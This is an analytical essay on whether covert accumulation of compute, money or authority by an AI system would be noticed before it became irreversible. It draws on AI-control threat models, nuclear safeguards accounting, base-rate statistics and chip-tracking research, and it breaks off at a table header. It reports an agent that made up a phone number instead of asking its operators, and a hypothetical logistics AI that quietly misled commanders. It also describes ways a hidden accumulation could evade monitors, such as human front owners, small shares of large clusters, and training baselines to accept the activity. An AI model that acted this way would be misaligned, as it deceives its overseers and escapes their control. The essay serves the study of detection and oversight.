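# Would large-scale resource accumulation by an AI system be noticed in time?

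## What would count as noticing in time, and who expects it

An AI system accumulates resources when it gains lasting use of computing power, money or decision-making authority that nobody knowingly granted it for that purpose. Many accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe include this stage, because a program working against human interests on a large scale would need machines to run on, money to spend, and people or institutions that act on its decisions. Researchers disagree about whether humans would notice the accumulation in time to undo it.

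Suppose an AI system comes to control 10,000 H100-equivalents that nobody meant it to have. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single H100, a data-center chip that Nvidia released in 2022. Ten thousand of them draw about 10 megawatts, roughly as much as 8,000 American homes, and cost something like $175 million a year to rent. Some people conclude that activity on this scale could not stay unnoticed, because it involves a bill, a power feed, a building and an approval for the spending. Others think it could, because any mid-sized AI company leaves the same traces.

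### The resources and their size

Compute means computing power, here mostly specialized AI chips and the data centers that run them. Capital is money and any other property a system can direct, such as bank balances, cryptocurrency, shares or buildings. Authority is permission to act or decide for others, ranging from a login for a company database to control of budgets, staff or public policy. A system can convert one kind of resource into another. For example, a system with authority over a purchasing budget can order compute, use it to do paid work, and pay people with the earnings.

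Under the definition, a model that serves customers on 100,000 chips has not accumulated resources if its owner put it there for that purpose. Neither has a faulty job that occupies a cluster for one afternoon, because it gains no lasting use of the cluster.

Three amounts of compute make convenient yardsticks.

| H100-equivalents | Power draw | Rent for one year at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
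| 10,000 | about 10 MW | about $175 million |
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | about $1.75 billion |
| 1,000,000 | about 1,000 MW | about $17.5 billion |

The power column allows a round one kilowatt per H100-equivalent. The chip draws up to 700 watts, and the rest goes to the server around it and to cooling. Real H100 installations tend to need somewhat more, while newer chips need less for the same amount of computing. The cost column assumes that each H100-equivalent is rented for all 8,760 hours of the year at $2 an hour. Rental prices change, and each 50-cent change alters the annual cost at the smallest size by about $44 million. An error of that size would matter to an auditor, but it would not change any of the arguments below.

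### Four steps, and a deadline

People who say that somebody would notice may mean any of four things. The first is that a trace exists, meaning any record or physical effect that an acquisition leaves, whether or not anyone looks at it. The second is an alert, meaning that a person or a monitoring system has flagged the trace. The third is attribution, the conclusion that a particular AI system is behind the activity, rather than its owner or another person. The fourth is that someone able to act believes that conclusion.

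A meter reading at a data center is a trace. If an analyst notices it and suspects a billing error, there has been an alert but no attribution. If an engineer works out the real cause but can't persuade anyone with the power to cut the supply, attribution has happened and the machines keep running. An argument that a large accumulation must leave traces therefore establishes only one of the four steps.

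An AI system's behaviour can leave a trace well before anyone notices it, as one small real case shows. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines how outsiders might detect AI systems that operate beyond human control, and draws on interviews with 14 specialists in security, open-source investigation and AI safety. In one of its examples, a research collaboration named CRUX had an AI agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools or accounts) build an iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, at a cost of about $1,000. At one point it made up a phone number instead of asking its operators for the correct one. Nobody noticed until the researchers went through the logs afterwards, even though they had set up the system to study the agent. Attribution then took no effort, because only one agent was at work.

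In some fields, it can take a great deal of effort to tell whether a technology has caused harm. When a vehicle crashes, investigators can usually tell whether the product failed, but when people blame a social media feed for some harm to society, researchers still argue about whether the feed caused it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw this contrast in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media.

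Noticing "in time" means noticing before the point of no return, the size beyond which people could no longer reverse the accumulation. People also have to trace the accumulation to the AI system, believe what they have found and respond before that point, so a three-month delay may be harmless if the accumulation grows slowly but ruinous if it grows fast. Nobody has measured how large the accumulation would have to be. For rented chips, the threshold may be quite high, as long as the provider can close the account and the system runs nowhere else. Working copies in other places lower it.

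When the resource is authority, the point of no return may have little to do with size in the ordinary sense. Bollinger and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a defense ministry hands military logistics to an AI system. Over six months the system reroutes supplies and makes purchases that depart from what commanders intended, and its explanations satisfy those who ask. The ministry finds out during fighting, when the supply chains depend too heavily on the system's choices for anyone to unwind them quickly. The case involves no hoard of chips or money. The ministry passes the point of no return when it can no longer bear the consequences of overriding the system.

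### Outside the developer, inside it, and by approval

How hard each step is depends on where the system runs, and three settings need separate treatment.

A system may run on machines that its developer neither owns nor monitors. Bollinger and colleagues profile such a system, a "power-seeking agent" that escapes and gathers compute, labour, finance and energy. Cloud providers, payment firms and landlords would each hold only part of the evidence. According to Bollinger and colleagues, attribution is easiest early on, while investigators can still connect the agent to the laboratory that built it, and gets harder as the agent acquires its own infrastructure. They also note that human intrusion campaigns take weeks or months, whereas an AI agent could carry out an acquisition in hours.

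A system may instead gather resources on its developer's own clusters. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, uses the term "rogue deployment" in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* for a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that agents inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment (*Progress Report*, 2026). Starting one falls far short of holding 10,000 H100-equivalents. But for a developer with a million H100-equivalents, 10,000 is only one percent of the total, and no outside landlord, bank or utility would see any change. The most useful traces here, such as odd allocations of compute or attempts to copy out a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model),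 are visible to the company and hardly anyone else.

The remaining setting is a deployment that the owners approved, in which the system uses its real permissions for more than they intended. Bollinger and colleagues treat this as the nearer danger, because it requires only abilities that AI systems already have. Everybody knows which system is running, but they may not see that its behaviour has stopped serving them, since a purchase it was entitled to make looks like any other purchase. In the case of the 10,000 H100-equivalents, the trace could be a growing cloud budget that a manager signed every quarter. To attribute that growth to the system, someone would have to establish that the manager had not really decided on it.

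### The case for expecting to notice

Power is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They grant that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing without limit. As they reconstruct the worry about superintelligence, more capability gives AI systems more power, and more power leads to a loss of control. They write that people with this worry have given up on preventing very capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power, and hope instead to give the systems good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor think society can keep power away from AI systems however capable they become, so in effect they expect large accumulations of resources to fail.

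Their main reason is that organizations let a system make consequential decisions only after it has performed reliably in less critical work. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as fast as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They treat the possibility that a system only pretends to behave as an engineering problem, which developers can address by examining its internals and using other AI systems to catch it. They also count the controls that institutions already apply to important decisions, such as financial controls and safety regulation, as layers of protection. They add monitoring, audits, automatic cut-offs, and the security rule of "least privilege", under which each actor gets only the access its task requires.

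This is a serious argument when applied to the 10,000 H100-equivalents. Somebody has to approve $175 million a year, and companies employed people to question such sums long before AI existed. The argument is strongest for approved deployments, where the proving period happens and the owner sets the permissions. For a system that has escaped from an inconspicuous user and copied itself, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the general hardening of infrastructure and security. They exclude military AI from their analysis and don't estimate how often the controls they list catch anything.

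Narayanan and Kapoor cite a sepsis prediction tool to explain why cautious sectors adopt AI slowly, but the example also counts against their view, because the tool passed its early test and then failed at the real task without any deception. The health-software company Epic sold it to hospitals after it had looked accurate in the company's internal validation. In use, it missed two thirds of cases and swamped physicians with false alerts. It failed partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which in a patient with sepsis suggests that the doctor has already recognized the problem.

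A period of good performance may weaken the controls that come after it. According to Bollinger and colleagues, as agents prove useful, their operators read the outputs less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and hand over decisions they never intended to give away. This claim rests on interviews and the researchers' synthesis, without a measured rate. If it holds widely, a system that performs reliably in minor roles gains authority and faces less scrutiny, so a test meant to filter out dangerous systems would also make operators less watchful of any that passed.

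The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes the proving period on different grounds. In its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), it argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace and that Narayanan and Kapoor have looked at the most conservative ones. While hospitals deliberated over sepsis tools, doctors began asking chatbots. The group cites one survey in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. Much of this use bypassed the institutions. The group also notes that in July 2025 the chatbot Grok declared itself "MechaHitler" after an update that nobody had properly tested, and that its owners soon put it back into service.

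These figures show that people adopt AI quickly and informally, but they are weaker evidence of how much authority people give it. A doctor who asks a chatbot to look over a treatment plan has given it no budget and no power to sign anything. Narayanan and Kapoor can also reply, as they do about the general public, that wide use may still amount to few hours of work. The case against their view is stronger for AI developers, which are lightly regulated, skilled with their own products, and quick to use new models internally. The long apprenticeship that Narayanan and Kapoor describe may hardly exist there.

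The AI Futures Project partly agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor. It accepts that control measures are valuable at an early stage and says they might work indefinitely if AI stayed roughly as capable as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but it doubts that AI will. It argues that ordinary security protects people against adversaries with limited means but is worth very little against one with the resources of a state. Part of the disagreement about whether accumulation would be noticed is therefore about how capable the system will be when it begins to accumulate resources, which no audit of today's controls can settle.

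### The case for doubt

Holden Karnofsky set out the other expectation in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI systems with roughly human abilities are coordinating to overthrow humanity, and considers whether they could succeed, so the post is not evidence that any system would try. He himself calls the part about avoiding shutdown speculative.

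In that part, AI systems need what he calls a headquarters, meaning property where they can run servers safely. Its official owners could be human allies whom the systems have persuaded, paid or threatened, and authorities could find it very hard to detect the danger and respond. He also considers a world in which people keep advanced AI scarce, so that a single escaped system has to start small. Its activity might look like that of a group of people renting servers for quantitative finance. He suggests that systems inside a company might appear to be working hard for their employer while the server farm in fact served their own ends.

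Hardly any of this depends on a lack of traces. There would be a lease, an invoice and a tax return, all with a human name on them. Karnofsky doubts that people would connect these records to an AI system and, later, that they would believe how serious the threat was. Even once it was clear that AI systems at some site were gathering resources and behaving badly, he writes, "the full scale and nature of the threat could easily remain ambiguous". He adds that by then the site might have enough allies and destructive capacity to make governments hesitate, much as they hesitate to attack a small country, so everyone would have noticed too late. He leaves open how many allies, each a potential witness, the plan needs and how long they would all keep quiet.

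His numbers allow a rough estimate of what the reference sizes could do. He assumes that a system with human-level abilities takes 10^14 operations per second to run. An H100 performs about 10^15 per second at full use, so 10,000 of them could run some 100,000 such systems at once. The report he draws on has a central estimate about ten times higher, which would reduce the number of systems to 10,000. In his best-known estimate, the compute that trains the first such system, 10^30 operations on his assumptions, could afterwards run several hundred million copies for a year. That would take roughly 30 million H100-equivalents, thirty times the largest reference size. In his story the developer supplies this compute openly, for profit, and the hidden part could be much smaller. Whether the danger of the hidden part depends on its absolute size or on its share of the world's compute is a separate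 question.

Karnofsky expects warning signs but doubts that they would be enough. He compares the situation to civil wars, which also have warning signs and still break out quickly once the rebels see a chance. Early failures by weak systems would still be very useful, because these systems misjudge what humans can detect and are easy to stop, and each one caught draws attention and gives people more time. Societies sometimes react strongly to a bad scare. As Narayanan and Kapoor recall, trading venues adopted circuit breakers after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, and fear of accidents held back nuclear power in many countries. If detected attempts later become less frequent, systems may have become safer, or they may have become better at predicting what gets detected. Training that punishes detected lies could produce either result, and the two would look alike from outside for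 some time.

### Hiding against growing

*Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, a short forum post, argues that an escaped AI system would have three conflicting tasks: hiding, improving itself to keep up with rival AI systems, and accumulating money, allies and compute. Large training runs and purchases would make it easier to detect, but if it lay low, it would fall behind competitors that have all the compute they want. It could alternate between hiding and growing, but that would slow it down. The post describes a rogue AI as an AI startup that must also conceal its owners and its final goals.

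A commenter objected that it is easy to keep large training runs secret, since the public knows no details about those of Safe Superintelligence or Thinking Machines, two well-funded young AI companies. Someone replied that the firms providing their data centers presumably know who their customers are. Both remarks seem right, since a company can hide its work from the public while its landlord, cloud provider and bank still know who it is.

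A system should also find it harder to stay hidden as it grows. At 10,000 H100-equivalents, it needs suppliers who will accept $175 million a year from a customer they have no special reason to study, such as Karnofsky's imaginary finance firm. At a million, it needs $17.5 billion a year and a gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Few organizations buy on that scale, and their suppliers know them well. A system could try to avoid such attention by staying small in each of many places, but that would require more accounts and intermediaries and involve more people who might talk. It could also find a powerful human partner who wants the same growth, which the post describes as the more likely route to a takeover. The purchases would then not need to be hidden, and the supplier's records would correctly name a human customer.

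## The arithmetic of rare events, delay and growth

A supplier's invoice is one record among millions, and someone has to pick it out, check it and act on it while the accumulation keeps growing. How well they can do this depends on how many innocent customers set off the same alert, how closely large accounts balance, and how much the accumulation grows during a delay. All three are simple to calculate, and both sides of the dispute rely on the results, usually without writing them out.

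### False alerts and the base rate

Suppose that banks, cloud providers and other firms have 100 million accounts in total, and that AI systems secretly control 100 of them. A detector flags 99% of those 100 accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. It produces 99 true alerts and about 100,000 false ones, so an investigator who opens an alert at random has roughly a one in a thousand chance of finding an account controlled by an AI system.

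Bayes' rule gives the same result in general form. Here P(bad | alert) means the probability that an account is bad, given that the detector has flagged it:

P(bad | alert) = P(bad) × P(alert | bad) / [P(bad) × P(alert | bad) + P(good) × P(alert | good)]

With the numbers above, this is (0.000001 × 0.99) / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.001), or about 0.001. P(bad) is the base rate, the share of examined cases that really are bad. People who hear that a test is 99% accurate tend to forget the base rate, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy.

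Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applies the rule to computer security. He assumes a system that writes a million log records a day, of which 20 come from two break-ins. If a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms would be genuine. If it caught only 70% of them, 58% of its alarms would still be genuine. But if it wrongly flagged one harmless record in a thousand, only about 2% of its alarms would be genuine, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concludes that a detector's performance depends mainly on how well it suppresses false alarms, and much less on how well it recognizes intrusions.

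He also thought that most human operators would stop trusting a device long before half its alarms were false. Beznosov's (2012) lecture slides, *Intrusion Detection*, are built around the same calculation and describe a single security officer who can respond to only a few of the alarms.

In the account example, though, the detector is still useful, because it cuts the pool from 100 million accounts to 100,000 and keeps 99 of the 100 bad ones. At an hour per alert, 50 investigators could review them all in a year. Banks in the United States alone already file millions of suspicious activity reports annually, so the volume is not unrealistic. But in that hour, the investigators would have to find new evidence that separates the 99 bad accounts from the rest.

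A second check can make alerts much more reliable. Before any check, the odds that an account is bad are about 1 to 1,000,000, meaning one bad account for every million good ones. A check multiplies these odds by the rate at which it flags bad accounts divided by the rate at which it flags good ones. Here that is 0.99 / 0.001 = 990, which brings the odds to about 1 to 1,000. A second check, equally accurate and independent of the first, multiplies them by 990 again. That leaves about 98 bad accounts for every 100 good ones, so about half the remaining alerts are real. After a third such check, hardly any good accounts would be left.

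Independence here means that a good account that fails the first check is no more likely than other good accounts to fail the second. Real checks are often not independent. A young AI company may set off one detector because its spending has jumped and another because its servers run all night, both for the same innocent reason. Suppose that 5% of the wrongly flagged accounts have some feature that always sets off the second detector. Both checks then flag about 5,100 good accounts and 98 bad ones, so fewer than 2% of the remaining alerts are real. A second detector that reads the same billing data may therefore add very little compared with a visit to the customer's office.

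The same problem affects misses. When two detectors each miss 1% of bad accounts and either can raise an alert, together they miss one in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but still 1% if they both miss the same accounts.

Security researchers have looked for ways to cope with a low base rate. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly but ignoring signals makes the detector useless, and proposes rules for how long to wait before responding. Erbacher et al. (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argue that analysts should study false alarms as closely as real ones. Both ideas seem sensible for accounts that stay much the same from month to month, but an accumulation that keeps doubling can grow much larger while analysts wait.

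The base rate also changes with the size of the holding sought. If only 50 organizations in the world bought a million H100-equivalents, a detector with the same 0.1% error rate would wrongly flag one of them about once in 20 rounds, and investigators could look at all 50. False alerts are therefore a much bigger problem when searching for many small holdings than for one huge one. The 99% detection rate is an assumption at any size, though, because nobody has a collection of confirmed AI accumulations on which to test a detector. The true number of bad accounts today may be zero, in which case every alert is false.

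### When large accounts never quite balance

Another way to look for a diversion is to check whether the accounts balance, without considering behaviour. Nuclear inspectors have used this method for half a century and found that it gets weaker as the volume of material grows.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civilian nuclear material stays in peaceful use. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the aim from the agency's standard agreement: "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". The IAEA sets numbers for both "significant" and "timely". Its safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount from which the making of a nuclear explosive could not be ruled out, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms.

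The time allowed for detection depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into weapon parts. The IAEA estimates seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds such as plutonium oxide, and one to three months for plutonium still inside used reactor fuel. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) lists the resulting detection goals as one month for separated plutonium, three months for used fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The inspectors worked out a dangerous amount and a deadline from engineering, which nobody has yet done for AI systems.

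To check a plant, inspectors compare what should be there with what is there. The difference is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero when the stock consists of countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, and any other figure calls for an investigation. When plutonium flows through a plant as liquid or powder, the IAEA expects some MUF even if nobody has taken anything, because powder sticks to equipment, some material leaves with the waste, and every instrument has some error. For a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, the expected error in the material balance is about 1% of the amount processed.

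In 1990 Marvin Miller of MIT worked out what this meant for a plant on the scale of Rokkasho in Japan, designed for 800 tonnes of fuel a year. As Lyman sets out the calculation, inspectors want a test that raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time and catches a real loss 95% of the time. If the errors follow a normal distribution, each of these demands takes up 1.645 standard errors. The smallest loss that satisfies both is therefore

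3.29 × relative error × plutonium processed between inventories.

With an error of 1%, one inventory a year and about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium, the result is 246 kilograms, or more than 30 significant quantities. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) give the same figure in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, but this isn't much of an independent check because Lyman worked on both papers. The arithmetic holds up, and Lyman's estimate that 8 kilograms is about 0.1% of the plant's yearly plutonium fits a throughput of 7.5 tonnes.

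One standard error at such a plant is about 75 kilograms, and the alarm sounds at a measured shortfall of about 123 kilograms. The chance of an alarm is 5% if nothing is missing and about 6% if 8 kilograms, enough for one bomb, are missing.

Inspectors can detect much smaller losses at a smaller plant with equally good instruments, because the measurement error grows with the flow of plutonium. At Tokai, an older Japanese plant, operators separated only 259 kilograms of plutonium in 2004, according to *Data*, an inventory published by Japan's Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC). For that amount, the same formula gives about 8.5 kilograms. This is close to one significant quantity, the amount needed for a bomb, which is 8 kilograms whatever the plant's size.

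Actual records have been messier than the formula. According to Lyman, Japan admitted in January 2003 that the plutonium measured at Tokai since 1977 was 206 kilograms less than the estimated deliveries. A few months later it reduced the figure to 59 kilograms, attributing the rest to waste and radioactive decay. Lyman doubts that anyone could know those amounts so precisely. The IAEA had acknowledged that large plants could not meet the goal of detecting the loss of one significant quantity, and for a time it used a looser target based on what the instruments could achieve.

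Miller suggested closing the balance more often. A plant of Rokkasho's size handles about 144 kilograms of plutonium in a week, so by the same formula a weekly balance would reveal a sudden loss of 5 kilograms. But a full inventory takes about a week, so plants turned to near-real-time accounting, in which operators estimate the material still inside the equipment while the process runs.

Frequent balances help less against someone who removes a little at a time, and how much they help again depends on whether the errors are independent. If each week's error is unrelated to the last, the errors partly cancel over a year and the smallest detectable total falls from 246 kilograms to about 34, ignoring the error in the inventories themselves. If a badly calibrated instrument produces the same error every week, the errors don't cancel and the smallest detectable total stays at 246 kilograms.

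Inspectors therefore added checks that do not depend on weighing material. Kuperman and colleagues describe seals on tanks of plutonium solution and cameras over the pools where used fuel is stored before processing. PNNL, an American national laboratory, records that a US-led program also recommended continuous monitoring of the solutions at Tokai. In 1997, after secret material and sites were discovered in some countries that had signed full inspection agreements, the IAEA adopted a model Additional Protocol, which widens inspectors' access to places a state has not declared. Some states also accept random inspections at short notice.

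These checks work because their errors have different causes; a faulty scale, for example, does not break a seal. But a reprocessing plant has far too many pipes and valves for cameras to cover, and the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that the Additional Protocol could not guarantee finding every secret site. Kuperman and colleagues also worry that the agency relaxes its accounting at declared plants in exchange for the protocol's wider access.

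A large loss can go unnoticed for months even when nobody is trying to conceal it. At Thorp, a British nuclear reprocessing plant, a pipe leaked solution containing an estimated 190 kilograms of plutonium. Lyman writes that nobody noticed the loss for eight months, although the operator had claimed that its near-real-time accounting was fully operational. The accounting department did raise the first alert, in March 2005, while several safety instruments were malfunctioning. Staff took another month to establish that there was a leak.

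An owner can count chips just as a plutonium plant can count fuel assemblies, so a missing rack is an anomaly. The work that the chips do is harder to account for, as plutonium in bulk form is, because some hours go to idle time, failed jobs and overheads that nobody records exactly. Suppose that a developer with a million H100-equivalents can account for their use to within a standard error of 1%. Unauthorized use of 10,000 of them would equal one standard error, and the inspectors' test would catch it about one time in four in any accounting period. A diversion would have to involve about 33,000 for the test to catch it 95% of the time. The 1% comes from plutonium plants and may be much too high or too low for a data center. Whatever the real figure, more unauthorized computing could go unnoticed at a bigger company with the same percentage error.

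### How much an accumulation grows during a delay

Plutonium that someone has hidden in a store does not multiply. An AI system that earns money and rents more compute with it might.

Let S be the size at which people could first detect the accumulation, and T the number of months it takes to double. After a delay of D months there have been D/T doublings, so the size is

S × 2^(D/T).

Let D run until someone has attributed the activity to the AI system, and let R be the further months that people need to agree on a response and carry it out. If N is the point of no return, they succeed only if S × 2^((D + R)/T) is still below N. Dividing by S and taking logarithms to base 2 gives the condition for noticing in time:

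D + R < T × log2(N / S)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two sizes. If S is 10,000 H100-equivalents and N is 1,000,000, the ratio is 100, or about 6.6 doublings. If each doubling takes three months, people have about 20 months in total. At the end of an 18-month investigation, the total would be 640,000 H100-equivalents, still below the limit, but a response that took another three months would come too late.

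The table varies the doubling time. Its last column uses the eight-month delay in detecting the Thorp leak, a real example from a closely monitored industry.

| Doubling time | Time for delay and response together | Size after an eight-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| half a month | 3.3 months | far above 1,000,000 |
| 1 month | 6.6 months | 2,560,000 |
| 3 months | 20 months | about 63,000 |
| 6 months | 40 months | about 25,000 |
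| 12 months | 80 months | about 16,000 |

The doubling time matters most, because the time available is proportional to it. The sizes at detection and at the point of no return matter less. Putting the point of no return at 500,000 H100-equivalents instead of 1,000,000 removes one doubling, or three months in the main example. Detecting the accumulation at 1,000 instead of 10,000 adds 3.3 doublings, or about ten months. So people who disagree tenfold about the dangerous size may still agree on whether a given monitoring system is fast enough, but people who disagree about growth probably won't.

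The main obstacle may be responding to a discrepancy once it is known. At a plutonium fuel plant, also in Tokai-mura, the MUF had reached about 69 kilograms by 1994. Inspectors wanted the operator to cut open its equipment and measure what had stuck inside, but the operator refused until an advocacy group made the dispute public. Lyman reports that bringing the figure below 10 kilograms then took more than two years and $100 million. Everyone involved knew of the discrepancy throughout. An accumulation that doubled every three months would have grown more than 250-fold in two years.

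Steady doubling is an assumption, and in some cases a poor one. Chips and power lines take time to build, so an accumulation might slow down as it gets larger. If it added a fixed 10,000 H100-equivalents a month, it would need more than eight years to go from 10,000 to a million. Growth can also come in a single step. If managers give a system control of a large budget all at once, there is no doubling time to put into the formula, and only a check before the decision would help.

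The point of no return may move. If it depends on an AI system's share of the world's compute, N grows with the total. Suppose the total doubles every 12 months while the accumulation doubles every three. The gap then takes about 27 months to close instead of 20. If the rest of the world's compute grows at least as fast as the accumulation, the gap never closes.

### Catching a slow drift

Monitoring systems often compare each month's reading with a fixed threshold. This works for sudden jumps, but a small, persistent excess may never cross the threshold, even though a year of such readings would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

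A cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of how far readings exceed their normal level. Each month the analyst subtracts the normal level and a small allowance for ordinary fluctuation from the reading, then adds the result to the total. If the total falls below zero, the analyst resets it to zero. The test raises an alarm when the total passes a set limit. Random ups and downs mostly cancel, so the total keeps rising only if the excess lasts.

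Suppose readings vary around a fixed average, and any reading more than three standard deviations from it triggers an alarm. False alarms then occur about once in 370 readings, according to *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide from the statistics software company SigmaXL. If the average rises by one standard deviation and stays there, this threshold takes about 44 readings to catch the change. A cumulative-sum test with an allowance of half a standard deviation and a limit of five standard deviations takes about ten readings, and raises a false alarm only about once in 465. In a simulated example in JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts*, a shift begins at the 36th group of measurements and the cumulative-sum test detects it at the 43rd.

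The choice of limit trades faster detection against fewer false alarms. TU Berlin's *CUSUM and Change Detection* states the aim formally as a short expected delay once a change has happened and a long expected time to a false alarm while nothing has changed. In the example, lowering the limit from five standard deviations to four shortens the delay from about ten readings to eight, but makes false alarms almost three times as frequent. Raising the limit is a fairly good trade, since each extra standard deviation adds only about two readings to the delay and makes false alarms almost three times rarer.

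Someone who checks a million accounts once a month with a limit of five would get about 2,000 false alarms a month. Raising the limit to about 12 would reduce that to roughly two a month, but a constant excess of one standard deviation would then take two years to detect.

Suppose the excess keeps growing instead of staying constant, and starts at half a standard deviation. Random noise is left out for simplicity. If the excess doubles every three months, the single-month threshold catches it after about eight months and the cumulative test after seven. If it doubles every 12 months, the threshold takes about 31 months and the cumulative test 16. With the stricter limit of 12, the cumulative test takes nine months in the fast case and 23 in the slow one. Adding up small excesses therefore saves the most time when growth is slow, when investigators also have the most time to spare. It saves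 little time when growth is fast, but even with the stricter limit, investigators would have 11 of the 20 months left if the accumulation reaches 10,000 H100-equivalents when the count begins.

All of this assumes a stable normal level. The test flags any lasting rise, whatever the cause, so a company whose lawful use of compute doubles every year will set it off repeatedly. An analyst can avoid this by raising the normal level with recent readings, but any unlawful growth then becomes part of the normal level too. Beznosov lists a related weakness of systems that learn what is usual for each user, which is that an attacker may train the system to treat illegitimate activity as ordinary. To tell lawful growth from unlawful growth, an investigator needs to know what the extra compute is for, and a running total of usage doesn't include that information.

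## Owned chips, buildings and electricity

An AI system with its own data center would need chips, a building and a power supply. Researchers have studied the traces that all three leave to find out whether governments could check compliance with an international agreement to limit AI development. They usually assume that a state is hiding the data center, but much of what they have found about chips and buildings applies to any owner.

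In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare the enforcement measures in eight proposals for such agreements. Enforcers would have to track new chips into monitored facilities, find existing undeclared chips, and make sure that the monitored facilities obey the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a violation could get before each task became impossible. They expect tracking and monitoring to remain fairly effective, because inspectors can follow each chip individually. As violations get smaller, they expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first, somewhere below 10,000 H100-equivalents, yet the proposals give more attention to monitoring known facilities.

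### From the factory to an owner

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins an AI chip to its memory. Three firms make that memory, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips in the next few years, because the plant would be too large and complex. An AI system would therefore have to get its chips from these producers, perhaps through several resellers.

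The public record becomes much less precise after the first sale. Koopmanschap and Barten use *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the AI industry. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. It assigned another 1.12 million to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. The total probably counts H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute.

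Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million chips with no known owner. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. If they are right, a hidden accumulation of a million H100-equivalents would have to include nearly all of these untraced chips, while one of 10,000 would need only about 1% of them.

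The limit is weaker than it looks, because Epoch AI estimates chip holdings from the chip makers' sales rather than by tracing each chip. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data center revenue, and Epoch AI divides this among the big technology companies using analysts' estimates and capital spending figures. The results have wide margins. The range for the chips that Google designs itself is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a gap of more than a million for one company's holdings of one kind of chip. If someone diverted 100,000 chips after the sale, these figures would not change. Google presumably has a far better count of its own chips, but outsiders can't see it.

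Epoch AI's figure for China leaves out chips smuggled past American export controls. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s into China in 2024, though the estimate has significant uncertainty. An A100 has about a third of the computing power of an H100, so the total may have been well under 100,000 H100-equivalents. The chips also went to many buyers. Even so, the estimate suggests that resellers can move chips on the scale of the smaller yardsticks without anyone knowing afterwards exactly how many went where.

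One prosecution gives an idea of the delays involved. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $30,000 each, that is some 5,000 chips. The evidence included false shipping papers and more than $50 million that investigators traced to China. The scheme lasted about seven months, and the guilty pleas came five months later. The announcement doesn't give the date of the first alert, so investigators may have become suspicious long before the scheme ended. In seven months, an accumulation that doubled every three months would grow fivefold.

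### Why cooling gives large sites away

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which has to leave the building. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents produces about 10 MW of heat. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site of this size removes it with tall cooling towers on the ground or a large water-cooled chiller plant, equipment that makes economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. The chips and their servers fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square meters, and few buildings that small need so much cooling. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

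The United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, most of them small, so 3% of the smaller ones is well over 100,000 buildings with a cooling tower of some kind. Many presumably have the modest rooftop type, which an analyst can distinguish from a row of tall towers on the ground. Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate how many small buildings have the larger type, so it is hard to say how many false alerts a nationwide search would produce.

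The difference from ordinary buildings shrinks with the site.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Heat | Typical cooling | Where else such equipment is common |
|---|---|---|---|
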